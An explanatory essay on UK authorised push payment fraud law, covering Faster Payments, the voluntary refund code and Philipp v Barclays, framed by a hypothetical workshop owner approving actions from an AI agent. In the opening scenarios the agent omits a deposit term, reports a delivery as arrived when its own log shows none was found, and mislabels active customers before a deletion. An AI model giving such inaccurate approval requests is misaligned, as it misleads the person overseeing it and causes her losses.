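# Who bears the loss when a deceived person approves a harmful action by an AI agent

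## Authorisation, consent and deception: the basic terms

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. Because the victim agreed to the payment and the bank followed the instruction, the usual remedy for theft from an account, a refund from the bank, does not obviously apply. Regulators, courts and legislators in the UK, the EU and elsewhere have spent about a decade deciding who should bear the loss. Criminals took £1.28 billion from UK accounts in 2025 through all types of payment fraud, in 4.06 million confirmed cases, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which draws on figures from banks and card companies.

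An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as making payments, sending messages or deleting files. Before acting, many agents describe the action to a person and ask for permission in a message called an approval request. If that message is wrong about something important, the person can approve a harmful action in good faith, much as a scam victim does.

### One approval, four versions

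The owner of a small furniture workshop uses an AI agent for her paperwork. The agent asks her to approve a £4,000 payment to a timber merchant she has bought from for years. She recognises the name and the amount is about what she expected, so she approves the payment and loses the money.

The case is invented, but companies already sell products that work this way. In *Claude for Small Business*, the AI developer Anthropic describes a product that works inside accounting and payment tools, and tells owners that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays". According to an Anthropic customer story, customers of Qonto, a provider of business accounts, hand its AI agents transfers as large as €100,000 but give the final approval themselves.

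The loss could have come about in several ways:

- Version A. A fraudster got into the merchant's email and altered the invoice so that it carried his own account details. The agent read the invoice and passed the false details on in good faith. The £4,000 went to the fraudster.
- Version B. The invoice was genuine, but under its terms the £4,000 was a deposit that the merchant would keep if she cancelled. The agent's summary left this out by mistake. She later cancelled the order, thinking that she could, and the merchant kept the money.
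- Version C. The agent wrote that the timber had arrived and matched the order. Its own log showed that it had searched for a delivery note and found none. The timber never came, and the merchant went out of business.
- Version D. There was no payment. The agent asked her to approve the deletion of 1,200 records of inactive customers. Several hundred of those customers had open orders, and she had no backup.

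Each version contains a misleading approval request, meaning one that misstates or omits something that matters to the decision, whatever the cause. The owner's part hardly changes, since she reads a plausible request and approves it each time. The source of the error and the parties involved do change. Version A involves a criminal and two banks, one at each end of the transfer. In versions B and C, the payee is genuine and the error arises inside the agent. Version D has no payee or bank, and no account statement shows the size of the loss.

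Version A adds an AI agent to a familiar crime, which the industry calls an invoice or mandate scam. These scams are in decline. Today's Conveyancer, a news site for property lawyers, reported 2,305 cases in 2025, down from 4,721 in 2020, with losses of £41.3 million in 2025. Meanwhile, UK Finance recorded the highest losses yet from purchase, investment and romance scams, in which the victim intends to pay the person who is cheating them.

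The Payment Systems Regulator, the UK body that later made the refund rules, classified these payments in *Which? push payments super-complaint* (2016), its response to a complaint from the consumer group Which?. An unauthorised payment is one made without the account holder's consent, for example by a thief using stolen login details. An authorised payment is one the account holder agreed to in the form arranged with the bank, even if they were deceived. An authorised payment can go wrong by reaching the wrong person, through a typing error or a trick, or by reaching the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster or a supplier whose goods or services disappoint. The regulator gave a real example of each kind of scam, and neither victim got his money back. Mr B moved £18,700 to a "safe" account after callers posing as his bank warned him about his own account. Mr S sent £4,500 for a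 motorhome that never arrived.

Version A belongs with Mr B's case. Versions B and C fit the regulator's categories badly, because the regulator drew them up for payers who read the invoice themselves. To the bank, both look like disputes with a genuine supplier, which *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) excludes from its definition of a scam on the ground that nobody has deceived the customer. But in B and C the customer did act on a false impression, which her own agent gave her.

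### How a bank transfer works, and why it is hard to undo

A bank transfer has four parties. The payer sends the money and the payee is to receive it. Each has an account with a payment firm, meaning a bank or other business that holds accounts or moves money. The payer's firm is the paying firm and the payee's firm is the receiving firm. A transfer is a "push" payment because the payer tells her own firm to send the money. In a "pull" payment, such as a card purchase or a direct debit, she gives the payee her card or account details and allows the payee to collect the money.

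Most transfers of this kind in the UK run over Faster Payments, which operates day and night, every day. *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), published by its non-profit operator, Pay.UK, describes the mechanics. The payer supplies the payee's name, account number and sort code (the number that identifies the bank or branch). The paying firm sends a message through the central system, and the receiving firm must accept or reject the payment within a few seconds. A payer who is online or on the phone learns the result within 15 seconds. After a plain acceptance the payee can normally use the money almost at once, though *How Faster Payments work*, Pay.UK's public explanation, allows for delays of up to two hours. The payee does not have to wait for the two firms to settle with each other, which they normally do three times each banking day through accounts at the Bank of England.

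Very little in this sequence tests whether the payment is a good idea. Pay.UK relies on the customer to check the sort code and account number before sending the payment. It expects the receiving firm to confirm that the account exists and can take the money, and it leaves fraud checks to each firm's own policy. A separate service, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the payer gives with the name on the account, and in version A it might well have shown a mismatch. But the owner's agent entered the details, so the careful checking the system depends on was left to the software, and a warning about the name would have helped only if it reached the owner.

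Once the payment has entered the central system, neither the payer nor her firm can revoke it, partly for technical reasons and partly because the money now belongs to the payee. The receiving firm credits the payee immediately and cannot then take the funds back without the payee's permission, as The Global Treasurer's *Benefits for beneficiaries* (2018) explains. A fraudster will not give permission and has good reason to move the money before the victim notices. If the receiving firm spots the fraud before it releases the funds, it can return them as a new payment, but it has little time to do so.

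Payment firms have a joint procedure for recovering money that someone has sent to the wrong account by mistake. The UK bank Griffin warns in *Credit payment recovery* that the procedure works on a "best endeavours" basis, with no guarantee of success. In one complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, Barclays argued that the procedure did not apply because the money had reached the account the customer meant to pay. On that reading, the owner in versions B and C could not ask her bank to try it.

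A card payment is easier to reverse. Card schemes such as Visa and Mastercard have a process called chargeback, which lets the customer's bank recover a payment from the seller. The Financial Ombudsman Service lists the usual grounds in *Problems with goods and services bought using a debit card or credit*: the goods never came, they were faulty or not as described, or the seller promised a refund and did not pay it. The customer usually has around 120 days to claim, but the bank does not have to start a chargeback, and the seller can contest one. If the owner had paid by card, version C would clearly have fitted the first ground. Version B would probably have failed, because the merchant supplied accurate terms and only the agent's summary left them out.

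For D there is no counterpart to either system. Whether the owner gets her records back depends on whether anyone kept a copy.

### Four questions about one approval

People arguing over a loss like this one can easily confuse four questions: who gave the instruction, whether that person agreed to the action, whether the agreement was informed, and who pays if it was not.

Authentication checks that an instruction comes from the right person, using a password, a fingerprint or a code sent to a phone. It does not show that the person understood the instruction. In the workshop case, authentication succeeds because the owner herself approved.

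For a payment firm, consent means agreement to the payment instruction. The owner gave that too, since nobody forced her or pressed the button for her. An AI agent adds a step, because she says yes to the agent, and the agent or the app it runs in then instructs the paying firm. The firm receives a name, an account number and an amount. It need not see what the agent wrote to her, and without that message it cannot check whether the payment matches what she was told.

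Her agreement was informed only if she knew the facts that mattered to the decision, and in all four versions she did not. Depending on the version, she wrongly believed that the account was the merchant's, that she could cancel, that the timber had arrived, or that the customers were inactive.

Deception changes what a person believes, but not who she is or whether she said yes. She can still be authenticated and she still consents, but her consent is not informed. A fraudster who can persuade the account holder to send the money does not need to steal her password. Every check against impostors correctly identifies her, and the money still goes to a criminal. Some of those who gave evidence to the Payment Systems Regulator in 2016 thought such scams had increased because firms had got better at stopping unauthorised payments, leading fraudsters to target customers instead.

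Most legal theorists hold that deception about something important undoes consent, so the owner in version A never really consented to pay the fraudster. Lay people generally think a person can be defrauded and still have consented, although they treat some lies differently from others, as Sommers (2020) found in *Commonsense Consent*. Similarly, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* that a seller's lie made little difference to whether people thought the written terms of a contract should bind the buyer. Payments law is mostly consistent with the lay view, although the EU is now redrawing its definition of an authorised payment. These findings don't settle who should bear the loss, but they suggest that a deceived person may never ask for the money back because she believes she consented.

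The line between agreeing and being informed is also easier to draw for payments than for other actions. A payment instruction specifies an account number and an amount in a fixed form, so it is clear what the payer agreed to, whatever she believed about it. Deletion requests have no standard form. If the agent showed the owner a list of 1,200 names, she agreed to delete those records, though under a false belief about them. If it wrote only "inactive customers" and then deleted active ones, she could fairly say that she never agreed to delete those records. In version D, then, even whether she consented depends on how precisely the approval request identified what the agent was about to do.

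The other three questions concern facts about one person on one morning, whereas who pays depends on legislation, a court ruling or a contract. Those who could bear the loss in version A include the owner, the two payment firms, the company that supplies the agent and the fraudster, if he is found. Whether the owner consented or was misled does not by itself determine which of them pays. The loss also need not fall on whoever caused it. UK Finance, which represents the banks, complains that they are the only sector that must refund victims, although 66 per cent of APP fraud starts online and another 17 per cent over telephone networks.

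Gross negligence is carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake, and a customer who shows it can lose the right to a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) requires a "significant degree of carelessness", which the payment firm must prove. Keeping a card's security code next to the card, where anyone can read it, is a standard example that *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law* (Braithwaite, 2026) takes from EU legislation. Approving a routine invoice from a known supplier is far less careless.

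Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that many payment firms raised this objection to refunds, arguing that customers who expect their money back have less reason to be careful when they pay. Consumer groups expected firms to work harder at preventing fraud if they had to pay refunds. The same reasoning applies to the company behind the owner's agent, which has less reason to make its approval requests accurate if the person who approves always bears the loss.

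## 2009 to 2019: deceived customers bear the loss, then a voluntary refund code

The UK took its rule on disputed payments from the EU. The Payment Services Regulations 2009 put the EU's first directive on payment services into national law. After a second directive, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017; "the UK 2017 Regulations") replaced them. Under both versions, a customer's right to a refund depends on whether she consented to the payment.

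### Consent in the agreed form

Under regulation 67, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it "in the form, and in accordance with the procedure" she has agreed with her payment firm. For an online transfer, that usually means logging in and pressing "confirm". The test does not cover what she believed about the payee or why she was paying. She can withdraw her consent only until the firm receives the order, so she cannot withdraw it if she discovers the fraud an hour later.

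If she did not consent, regulation 76 requires the paying firm to refund her by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The firm must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that somebody used her card or password does not necessarily show that she authorised it. Regulation 77 lets the firm make her bear up to £35 of the loss in some cases, such as when a thief used a stolen card. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or failed through gross negligence to protect her security details or report a theft promptly.

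A deceived customer who pressed "confirm" had none of this protection. She had consented in the agreed form, so the duty to refund never arose. As the Payment Systems Regulator explained in 2016, when the 2009 version was in force, she could challenge the payment's validity once she discovered the fraud, but this was little use if the criminal had disappeared with the money. Being careful did not help her either, because the gross negligence test applies only to unauthorised payments. A careful customer deceived by an expert could not get her money back, even though a customer who carelessly let a thief learn her password could.

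The rule followed from the bank's main duty, to carry out its customer's instructions. A bank that fails to carry out a valid instruction owes the customer damages. It can warn her or try to talk her out of a payment, but if she insists, it has to pay. The exceptions are narrow. A bank should hold back if it suspects money laundering, or if it knows that someone acting for the customer is trying to take her money. *Philipp v Barclays* later tested the second exception. The regulator saw the customer's liability as reflecting how little the paying firm could do to stop her.

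The courts reached the same result for Tidal Energy, a company in much the same position as the workshop owner in version A. It meant to pay its supplier but sent the money using account details that a fraudster had substituted. The name it gave did not match the name on the account, but the bank had checked only the account number and sort code, which was standard practice. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that the bank owed no compensation, because the company had contracted on the basis of that practice.

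### Two phone calls

Which?'s *Consumer safeguards in the market for push payments* (2016) describes two complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service that were almost identical except for who made the transfer. Mrs E and Ms L each took a call from someone posing as her bank. Each then rang the bank's number to check, not realising that the caller had stayed on the line.

Mrs E gave a fraudster enough security information to get into her internet banking and transfer £5,600. Her bank refused to refund her, saying she had let the fraudster in. The ombudsman ordered a full refund, reasoning that she could not have known how the trick worked and had not been grossly negligent. Ms L logged in herself and sent her money to an account a fraudster had named. The ombudsman understood why she thought the bank should refund her, but did not order a refund because the bank had done what she asked.

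Both women believed they were dealing with their bank, and both reported the fraud the same day. Which? called such outcomes perverse, because a victim's chance of a refund depended on how the scammer took the money.

### The 2016 super-complaint

Only certain consumer bodies can make a super-complaint, which is a formal complaint about a whole market. The consumer body Which? sent its super-complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator on 23 September 2016, and the regulator had 90 days to respond.

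The complaint was mainly about incentives. Banks had to refund unauthorised payments, and they had built elaborate systems to prevent them, including software that flagged unusual card spending. Which? found no comparable effort where deceived customers bore the loss, even though banks, unlike customers, can vet the people who open accounts and watch how they use them. But a bank that spent money removing fraudsters from its own accounts would mostly protect other banks' customers, so no bank had much reason to act first.

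One example is close to version A without the AI agent. A record label manager and her husband received a genuine invoice for £27,829 from their builder. Three days later, a second email came from an address that differed from the builder's by one letter, with new bank details. They paid £25,000, their daily limit, and could not recover it. Their bank declined responsibility because they had authorised the transfer. The fraudster's bank told the *Guardian* that it did not report scam claims to the police "because the bank is not the victim".

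Which? proposed two remedies. Under option A, banks would refund every deceived customer who had not acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, as they already did for unauthorised payments. Under option B, banks would have to meet set standards for managing risk, and a bank would refund a customer only if it had broken those standards. The choice matters most when neither the customer nor the bank has done anything wrong, because the bank then bears the loss under A and the customer bears it under B. Which? saw good reasons for A, because a bank that has to pay even when it is blameless has a reason to keep looking for better ways to stop scams, whereas a bank under B could stop once it had met the standards.

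In December 2016 the Payment Systems Regulator declined to pursue either option for the time being, because it thought there was too little evidence to justify them and worried about unintended consequences. It accepted part of the diagnosis, agreeing that paying firms already had reasons to protect their own customers but that receiving firms, where the fraudsters held their accounts, had weaker ones. It was less persuaded by comparisons with credit cards. A card company that refunds a customer can usually reclaim the money from an established business, whereas scammers try to avoid being found.

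The regulator instead agreed a programme with the banking industry to collect proper statistics, settle what information firms could lawfully share, and agree how to respond when a victim reported a scam. Some banks had been slow to respond. In an ombudsman review of phone scams that Which? cited, more than three quarters of victims had reported the scam within a day, but 34 per cent of paying banks took over 12 hours to contact the receiving bank.

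Nobody knew how large the problem was, so the regulator asked the six largest payment firms for their records, commissioned a survey of the public, and obtained an analysis of crime data from the Office for National Statistics. It also looked at reports victims had made to Which? online.

| Source of the figures | Estimated scams a year | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Records of a few payment firms, scaled up | 48,000 | 11% of disputed payments refunded |
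| Office for National Statistics crime survey | 43,000 | No figure |
| Survey of about 2,000 adults | 855,000 | 71% of victims got all or most of it back |
| 670 reports to Which? | No estimate | 48% of victims recovered nothing |

The highest estimate comes from a survey in which about 40 people, 2 per cent of respondents, said they had fallen for a scam in the past year. Most of them had lost less than £1,000, whereas the average loss in the firms' records was around £3,000, so the survey may have picked up many small losses that never reached a bank's fraud team. Because the figures were so uncertain, the regulator could hardly estimate the cost of compulsory refunds. But the lack of data also supported Which?'s case, since banks had little reason to count losses they did not bear.

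The consultancy Huntswood (2018) reported that consumers lost £92.9 million in 31,510 cases in the first half of 2018, an average of nearly £3,000 a case.

### The voluntary code of May 2019

The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how banks treat their customers, also examined how banks handled these scams. It found their procedures often unclear and inconsistently applied, as Today's Conveyancer reported in *FCA responds PSR report*. In 2018 the Payment Systems Regulator set up a group of industry and consumer representatives, with an independent chair, to write common rules on refunds. The group produced the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which came into force in May 2019.

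Payment firms could choose whether to sign the code. Nine had signed by late 2020, and the code eventually covered ten, including the largest UK banks. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The contingent reimbursement model (CRM) code* lists consumers, micro-businesses and small charities as the customers it protected. The workshop owner in version A could therefore have made a claim if her business counted as a micro-business and her bank had signed.

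Under the code, a payment firm should by default refund the victim of an APP scam. The law firm Foot Anstey warned in *The contingent reimbursement model* that this was not a right to a refund in all circumstances. Another law firm, BCLP, summarised the main exceptions in *Authorised Push Payment Scams The Voluntary Code*. A payment firm could refuse if the customer had ignored warnings it gave in line with the code, or had paid without a reasonable basis for believing that the transaction was legitimate. It was to refund vulnerable customers regardless.

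These exceptions required more care from customers than the law on unauthorised payments did. A customer who was careless, but far from grossly negligent, could lack a reasonable basis for her belief. Someone in Ms L's position might now get a refund, but on worse terms than Mrs E. The workshop owner recognised the merchant's name and the amount, which looks like a reasonable basis. But her bank might have argued that she should have opened the invoice instead of relying on the agent's summary.

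The drafters also had to decide who would bear the loss when the customer had taken care and neither firm had broken the code, the case on which options A and B differed. In its response to the *Authorised Push Payment Scams Steering Group consultation* (2018), Which? strongly supported refunds for all victims who had taken the required care. The code adopted that principle, and a "no blame" fund paid for such refunds.

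How to pay for these cases in the long run remained in dispute. Which? later argued that firms should be free to pay for no-blame refunds themselves, because this might persuade more of them to sign the code, although it thought an industry fund would be better in the long term. Foot Anstey expected customers to plead vulnerability in most cases, and thought firms facing a difficult judgement might be inclined to fall back on the fund.

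### One code, different results

Between May 2019 and February 2020, the share of losses that firms refunded ranged from 6 to 63 per cent. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the Financial Conduct Authority on consumers' interests, cited these figures in its response to the Payment Systems Regulator. It added that victims had got back less than half of the losses assessed under the code, including recovered money. The tenfold difference suggests that firms were applying the code's exceptions differently, though some of the gap may reflect the kinds of scam their customers fell for.

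The code said a firm "may choose" to refuse a refund, and the firm made the first judgement on whether its own warning was good enough and whether the customer's belief was reasonable. Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* reported a complaint from Which? that banks were refusing refunds on the basis that they had shown a fraud warning at the point of payment. But a customer who pays despite a warning has not necessarily been careless. In 2016, Which? had cited research suggesting that many victims know about scams but cannot overcome the urge to comply that a fraudster triggers.

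In 2020 the Lending Standards Board, the industry body that oversaw the code, reviewed the scam warnings of all nine signatories. In June 2021 it issued a formal warning to every signatory, after a follow-up review of refunds found less progress than it had expected. It told them to make refund decisions more consistent, identify vulnerable customers better, improve their scam warnings and keep better records.

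In *CRM Code for Authorised Push Payment fraud winds down*, the board reported that signatories refunded 73 per cent of their customers' losses in 2023, up from 23 per cent in 2018, the year before the code began. The figures cover different groups, since nobody had signed in 2018, and the board was reporting on a scheme it ran itself, but the increase is too large to dismiss. The effect on crime is harder to judge. The average loss per case among covered customers fell to £1,600, from £4,200 in 2018, but the number of cases was still growing by 12 per cent a year in 2023.

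A customer whose bank refused a refund could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and does not have to follow the law strictly. Before the code, it had occasionally held a bank responsible for a scam. In 2012 it found against a receiving bank that had identified one incoming transfer as a security risk but still let its customer move other large sums out of the account. The code gave the ombudsman a written standard to apply, and complaints from customers covered by the code were more likely to succeed than complaints from others. This suggests that signatories were refusing refunds they should have paid. The ombudsman could correct those decisions only for customers who complained.

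Firms outside the code had no general duty to refund blameless customers, although some did so voluntarily, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams* (2021). The code covered over 90 per cent of reported cases in 2023, but the Lending Standards Board noted that more than half of the complaints to the ombudsman about refunds came from customers it did not cover.

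By 2021, support for compulsory rules extended well beyond consumer groups. The minister Lord Agnew told Parliament in a written answer that firms were interpreting the code differently and that it did not cover all of them (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Funds Transfer*, 2021). The Financial Services Consumer Panel wanted firms to refund every victim who had not been grossly negligent, and to give the customer the benefit of any doubt. Parliament's Treasury Committee and UK Finance, which represents banks, also wanted regulation to set the standards for refunds. Banks that had signed the code had a commercial reason to agree, since they were paying for refunds that their competitors could avoid.

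The compulsory scheme did not replace the code until October 2024. One obstacle was that it was unclear whether the Payment Systems Regulator had the power to require refunds. The consumer group Which? asked the government to settle the question and, if necessary, give the regulator that power.

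## 2018 to 2023: the Philipp v Barclays case

Fiona Philipp, a music teacher, and her husband Robin, a retired doctor, lost £700,000 to a fraudster in March 2018. The voluntary code did not apply to their loss because it came into force more than a year later and never covered payments abroad. While regulators and banks were arguing over refunds, Mrs Philipp sued Barclays. To win, she had to show that the bank had broken its contract with her or failed in a duty of care.

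### The fraud

In February 2018 a man told Dr Philipp that he worked for the Financial Conduct Authority and was investigating a fraud inside HSBC and Tilney, the investment firm that held much of Dr Philipp's savings. He said the Philipps needed to move their money to "safe accounts". When Dr Philipp rang what he thought was HSBC's fraud department, he reached the same man. Another call appeared to come from the National Crime Agency's number.

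On 5 March a detective visited the couple and told them she believed someone was defrauding them. The fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police, and that day Dr Philipp moved £950,000 from Tilney to his wife's account at Barclays. On 10 March the couple went to a branch, where Mrs Philipp sent £400,000 to an account in the United Arab Emirates in the name of Lambi Petroleum Ltd. Dr Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before. Three days later Mrs Philipp sent £300,000 to another company in the Emirates. Before making each payment, Barclays telephoned her, and she confirmed that she had requested it and wanted to go ahead. She says nobody at the bank gave her a scam warning, which Barclays does not accept.

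The police alerted Barclays on 16 March, and it froze the account. Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 on 19 March, and the couple told the bank's fraud team that they would lose a contract if the money did not go that day. Barclays still refused. The couple realised what had happened only after a third police visit, and Mrs Philipp told the bank on 27 March. Barclays first tried to recall the earlier payments on 31 May and recovered nothing.

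### The Quincecare duty

Mrs Philipp relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a 1988 High Court decision reported in 1992. Barclays had agreed to lend a company called Quincecare the money to buy four chemist shops. The company's chairman, Harry Stiller, had the bank send the money to a firm of solicitors, had the solicitors forward it to the United States, and stole it. When Barclays sued for repayment, the company argued that the bank should not have followed Stiller's instructions.

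The judge, Mr Justice Steyn, thought the bank's duty to carry out a valid order promptly conflicted with its duty to take reasonable care in doing so. As a compromise, he held that a bank must hold back a payment while it has reasonable grounds to believe that the order is an attempt to steal the customer's money. Barclays had no such grounds, so the company lost. The rule, which became known as the Quincecare duty, attracted little attention until 2017, when the High Court found the investment bank Daiwa liable under it. Daiwa had paid out a company's money on the orders of its sole shareholder, despite obvious signs that he was defrauding the company.

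The duty now has a different legal basis, which the Supreme Court supplied in Mrs Philipp's case. It comes from the law of agency, in which an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A company authorises its chairman to give instructions to its bank.
2. That authority covers only honest acts in the company's interests, since no sane principal would agree to let an agent rob it.
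3. A chairman who orders a payment in order to steal the money therefore has no actual authority to order it.
4. The bank can usually still rely on his apparent authority, because the company presented him as someone entitled to give instructions.
5. That reliance must be reasonable. If there are signs that would make a reasonable banker ask questions, the bank must check with the company before paying.
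6. If the bank pays without checking and the order turns out to be a fraud, it has paid without the company's authority and cannot take the money from the company's account.

The last step gives the customer a strong claim. To get the payment itself back, she does not have to prove that the bank's questions would have exposed the fraud.

### The Court of Appeal extends the duty

In 2021 a High Court judge dismissed Mrs Philipp's claim without a trial. He thought the duty she proposed would be unworkable and would extend *Quincecare* beyond its principle. The Court of Appeal disagreed in March 2022. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, Lord Justice Birss (2022) accepted that every leading case had involved a dishonest agent, but thought their reasoning did not depend on one.

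Birss began from the settled point that a bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment for her. A bank would be liable if it carried out an order that it knew would hand her money to a thief. Under earlier cases, it would also be liable if the circumstances would have made an ordinary prudent banker suspicious. He reasoned that this test could apply equally well when the customer had given the order herself, because the duty existed to protect her. Barclays had to argue that even a bank that knew about the fraud would owe its customer only a duty to pay, though money-laundering rules would stop the payment in practice. Birss rejected this argument.

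He also thought the duty could be workable. What counts as suspicious depends on ordinary banking practice, so a duty to question a payment of £400,000 to an overseas petroleum company would not oblige banks to question millions of small transfers. Industry codes, including the voluntary refund code, were evidence of what banks could manage. He left it to a trial to decide whether Barclays should have been suspicious in March 2018. The trial would also have had to consider whether questions would have made any difference, given that the couple were lying to the bank and did not trust the police.

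### The Supreme Court refuses

Barclays appealed, and on 12 July 2023 five Supreme Court justices unanimously found in its favour on this point. Lord Leggatt (2023) wrote the judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. He thought the Court of Appeal had followed Steyn's reasoning correctly, but that the reasoning was wrong because the two duties cannot conflict. The duty of care governs how a bank carries out an instruction, for example when the customer has not specified the method of payment or has written something ambiguous. If her instruction is clear and valid, the bank has no choice to make and must pay.

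Leggatt kept the result in *Quincecare* but based it on the agent's lack of authority. The duty therefore could not help Mrs Philipp, because the bank's questions are meant to establish whether the customer really authorised the payment, and she plainly had.

Her lawyers argued that she had not "really intended" to pay criminals, since she believed the accounts were safe. Leggatt replied that an intention based on a mistaken belief is still a real intention, even when someone else's lie caused the mistake. He quoted an earlier judge, Lord Nicholls: "Fraud does not negative a state of mind." In English law, fraud does not usually cancel consent to a transaction. It gives the victim a right to set the transaction aside against the fraudster, but not against innocent parties. Barclays had not deceived her, so although she could claim the money from the fraudster, the fraud "does not invalidate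 the instruction or give rise to any claim against the bank".

### Testing the reasoning

The bank's duty to obey protects the customer's control over her own money. Someone buying a house needs to know that her bank will pay on the day, whatever it thinks of the price. Leggatt cited a New Zealand case in which a bank refused a payment because it reasonably believed that paying would make it party to a breach of trust. No evidence of wrongdoing emerged, and New Zealand's Supreme Court held that the bank's reasonable belief was no defence.

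But Barclays' standard terms had already weakened that protection by allowing the bank to refuse any payment it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, including deception of the customer. This entitled it to block the last £250,000, so Mrs Philipp's control over her money already depended partly on the bank's judgement. Leggatt answered that the right to refuse a payment did not oblige the bank to do so, and that a court cannot add a promise to a contract if it conflicts with the usual terms of such contracts. This is orthodox contract law, although personal customers rarely have any say in their bank's standard terms.

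Leggatt's treatment of what the bank knew is easier to criticise. He left open whether a bank must speak up when it knows something important that the customer does not, such as a police tip-off about the payment. The idea comes from an Australian judge, who gave the example of a carrier told to leave goods on a loading platform. It would be unreasonable to follow that order if the carrier found the platform about to burn. Leggatt thought this could not help Mrs Philipp before 16 March, because she knew as well as the bank did how much she was sending, where and to whom. But she did not understand what those facts suggested together. A bank that has seen many "safe account" scams may recognise a pattern that its customer cannot. Birss's test would take that experience into account, whereas Leggatt's depends only on whether the customer knew the individual facts. The difference might not have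 mattered here, since a detective had already told the couple what she suspected and they had not believed her.

The best-known academic criticism comes from Professor Peter Watts, a leading expert on agency law, who favours a narrower duty. According to DLA Piper's *Key lessons for New Zealand banks from the UK Supreme Court* (2023), he called the court's approach to agency "wrong". In earlier articles, which Leggatt discusses in the judgment, Watts argued that the customer directly authorises the bank to follow the agent's instructions, so the bank should obey unless it knows that the agent is dishonest or deliberately ignores the signs. That duty would not have helped Mrs Philipp. Leggatt replied that, unless the contract clearly provides otherwise, a customer does not authorise a bank to follow orders that a reasonable banker would have questioned.

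Mrs Philipp's supporters also thought it illogical for companies to have a protection that individuals lacked. Leggatt answered that the duty protects anyone who lets another person operate an account, including the holders of a joint account, and that similar reasoning applies if the bank has grounds to think a customer lacks mental capacity. Companies are still much more likely to benefit from a rule about dishonest agents, because they can act only through people. The rule does not help a customer of sound mind who runs her own account.

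Leggatt thought that courts were the wrong bodies to decide who should bear these losses, and he did not say that deceived customers ought to. A court rules on past events and must identify duties that it would be fair to apply to the parties at the time. Regulators and legislators can consult widely, compare costs, set financial limits and choose a starting date. They can also set cut-offs that have no basis in principle but produce a workable compromise. Brown, Shillito and McIlroy also concluded, in *Any protection against authorised push payment fraud?*, that it was now for Parliament and regulators to act. McIlroy had represented Which?, the consumer group that joined the case in support of Mrs Philipp.

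Thirteen days before the judgment, Parliament had enacted the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Act instructed the Payment Systems Regulator to require refunds, which ended the doubt about the regulator's powers. It also changed a provision of the UK 2017 Regulations that treated a payment as correctly made once it had gone to the account number the customer gave. But the Act covered only payments over the UK's Faster Payments system, so it would not have helped the Philipps even if it had been in force in 2018.

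### Claims for failing to recall the money

The Supreme Court allowed Mrs Philipp to continue only her claim that Barclays should have tried sooner to recover the money, and only for the period after 27 March, when she reported the fraud. Before then, Leggatt said, the bank had no authority to reverse payments that she still wanted. After her report, staff arguably should have asked whether she wanted the bank to attempt a recall. He thought the chance of recovering anything was slim, but left that question for a trial.

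Lawyers call this possible obligation the "retrieval duty", and later claimants have tried to extend it to the receiving bank. In 2016, CCP Graduate School made 15 payments totalling almost £416,000 to a fraudster's account at Santander. By the time the school told its own bank, NatWest, only £5.39 remained. In 2024 a High Court master, a judge who handles the preliminary stages of cases, thought it arguable that Santander should have helped to trace the money. Banks already offer one another indemnities so that a bank further down the chain can freeze funds without bearing the risk of a claim from its own customer.

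Mrs Justice Eady (2025) overturned that decision in *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited*. She saw the possible duty to recall money as part of a bank's duty to find out what its own customer wants and do it. The school was not Santander's customer, so Santander owed it no such duty. This follows from *Philipp*, but it exempts the bank that may be best placed to freeze the money.

Fraudsters deceived Mr Larsson into transferring money to five accounts at Revolut, a payment firm where he was also a customer. He argued that Revolut therefore owed him a duty as the receiving firm, but the High Court refused to recognise one. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in December 2024.

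Claims against the victim's own bank have done slightly better. In 2025 the High Court considered a claim by Dawn Barclay-Ross, who had no lawyer, over payments from her Starling Bank accounts to an account in the United States. Starling had tried to recall the money but failed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court allows claim based on retrieval duty of sending bank* (2025) explains that the court struck out much of her claim but let her rewrite the part about the recall. If she won, she would receive damages only for the lost chance of getting money back, which may be worth little because fraudsters empty accounts quickly. By summer 2026 no trial had settled the scope of a bank's duty to try to retrieve payments. RPC's *Payment fraud* said then that both victims and payment firms would welcome such a trial.

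### An agent's instruction and a principal's approval

The *Quincecare* duty still applies when a customer's agent is dishonest, and some fraud victims have tried to fit their claims within it. In *Moorwand v Hamblin*, the victims sued a payment firm in the name of the company that the fraudster had used to cheat them. The company was the firm's customer, so they could present the fraudster as its dishonest agent. Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Appeal reinstates decision of no breach of Quincecare duty* (2026) reports that the claim failed because nothing had put the firm on notice of wrongdoing. According to Wright's *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin & Ors*, the case cost about £1 million, although the claim was for just under £160,000. Solicitors Journal's *Denaro (UK) Limited v Bracken* describes another case, in which the High Court let a company's liquidators take Barclays to trial over two directors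 who had allegedly used the company to run a Ponzi scheme.

Suppose the workshop owner employs a human bookkeeper instead of an AI agent. If he uses his access to her account to send himself £4,000, he acts without authority, and a bank that ignored clear warning signs would have to restore the money. If he instead shows her a false invoice and she presses "confirm", she gives the instruction herself. On Leggatt's reasoning, the bank does not need to check it, and she can recover the money only from the bookkeeper. Her claim against the bank depends on who gave the instruction, even though the bookkeeper is equally dishonest and she loses the same amount in both cases.

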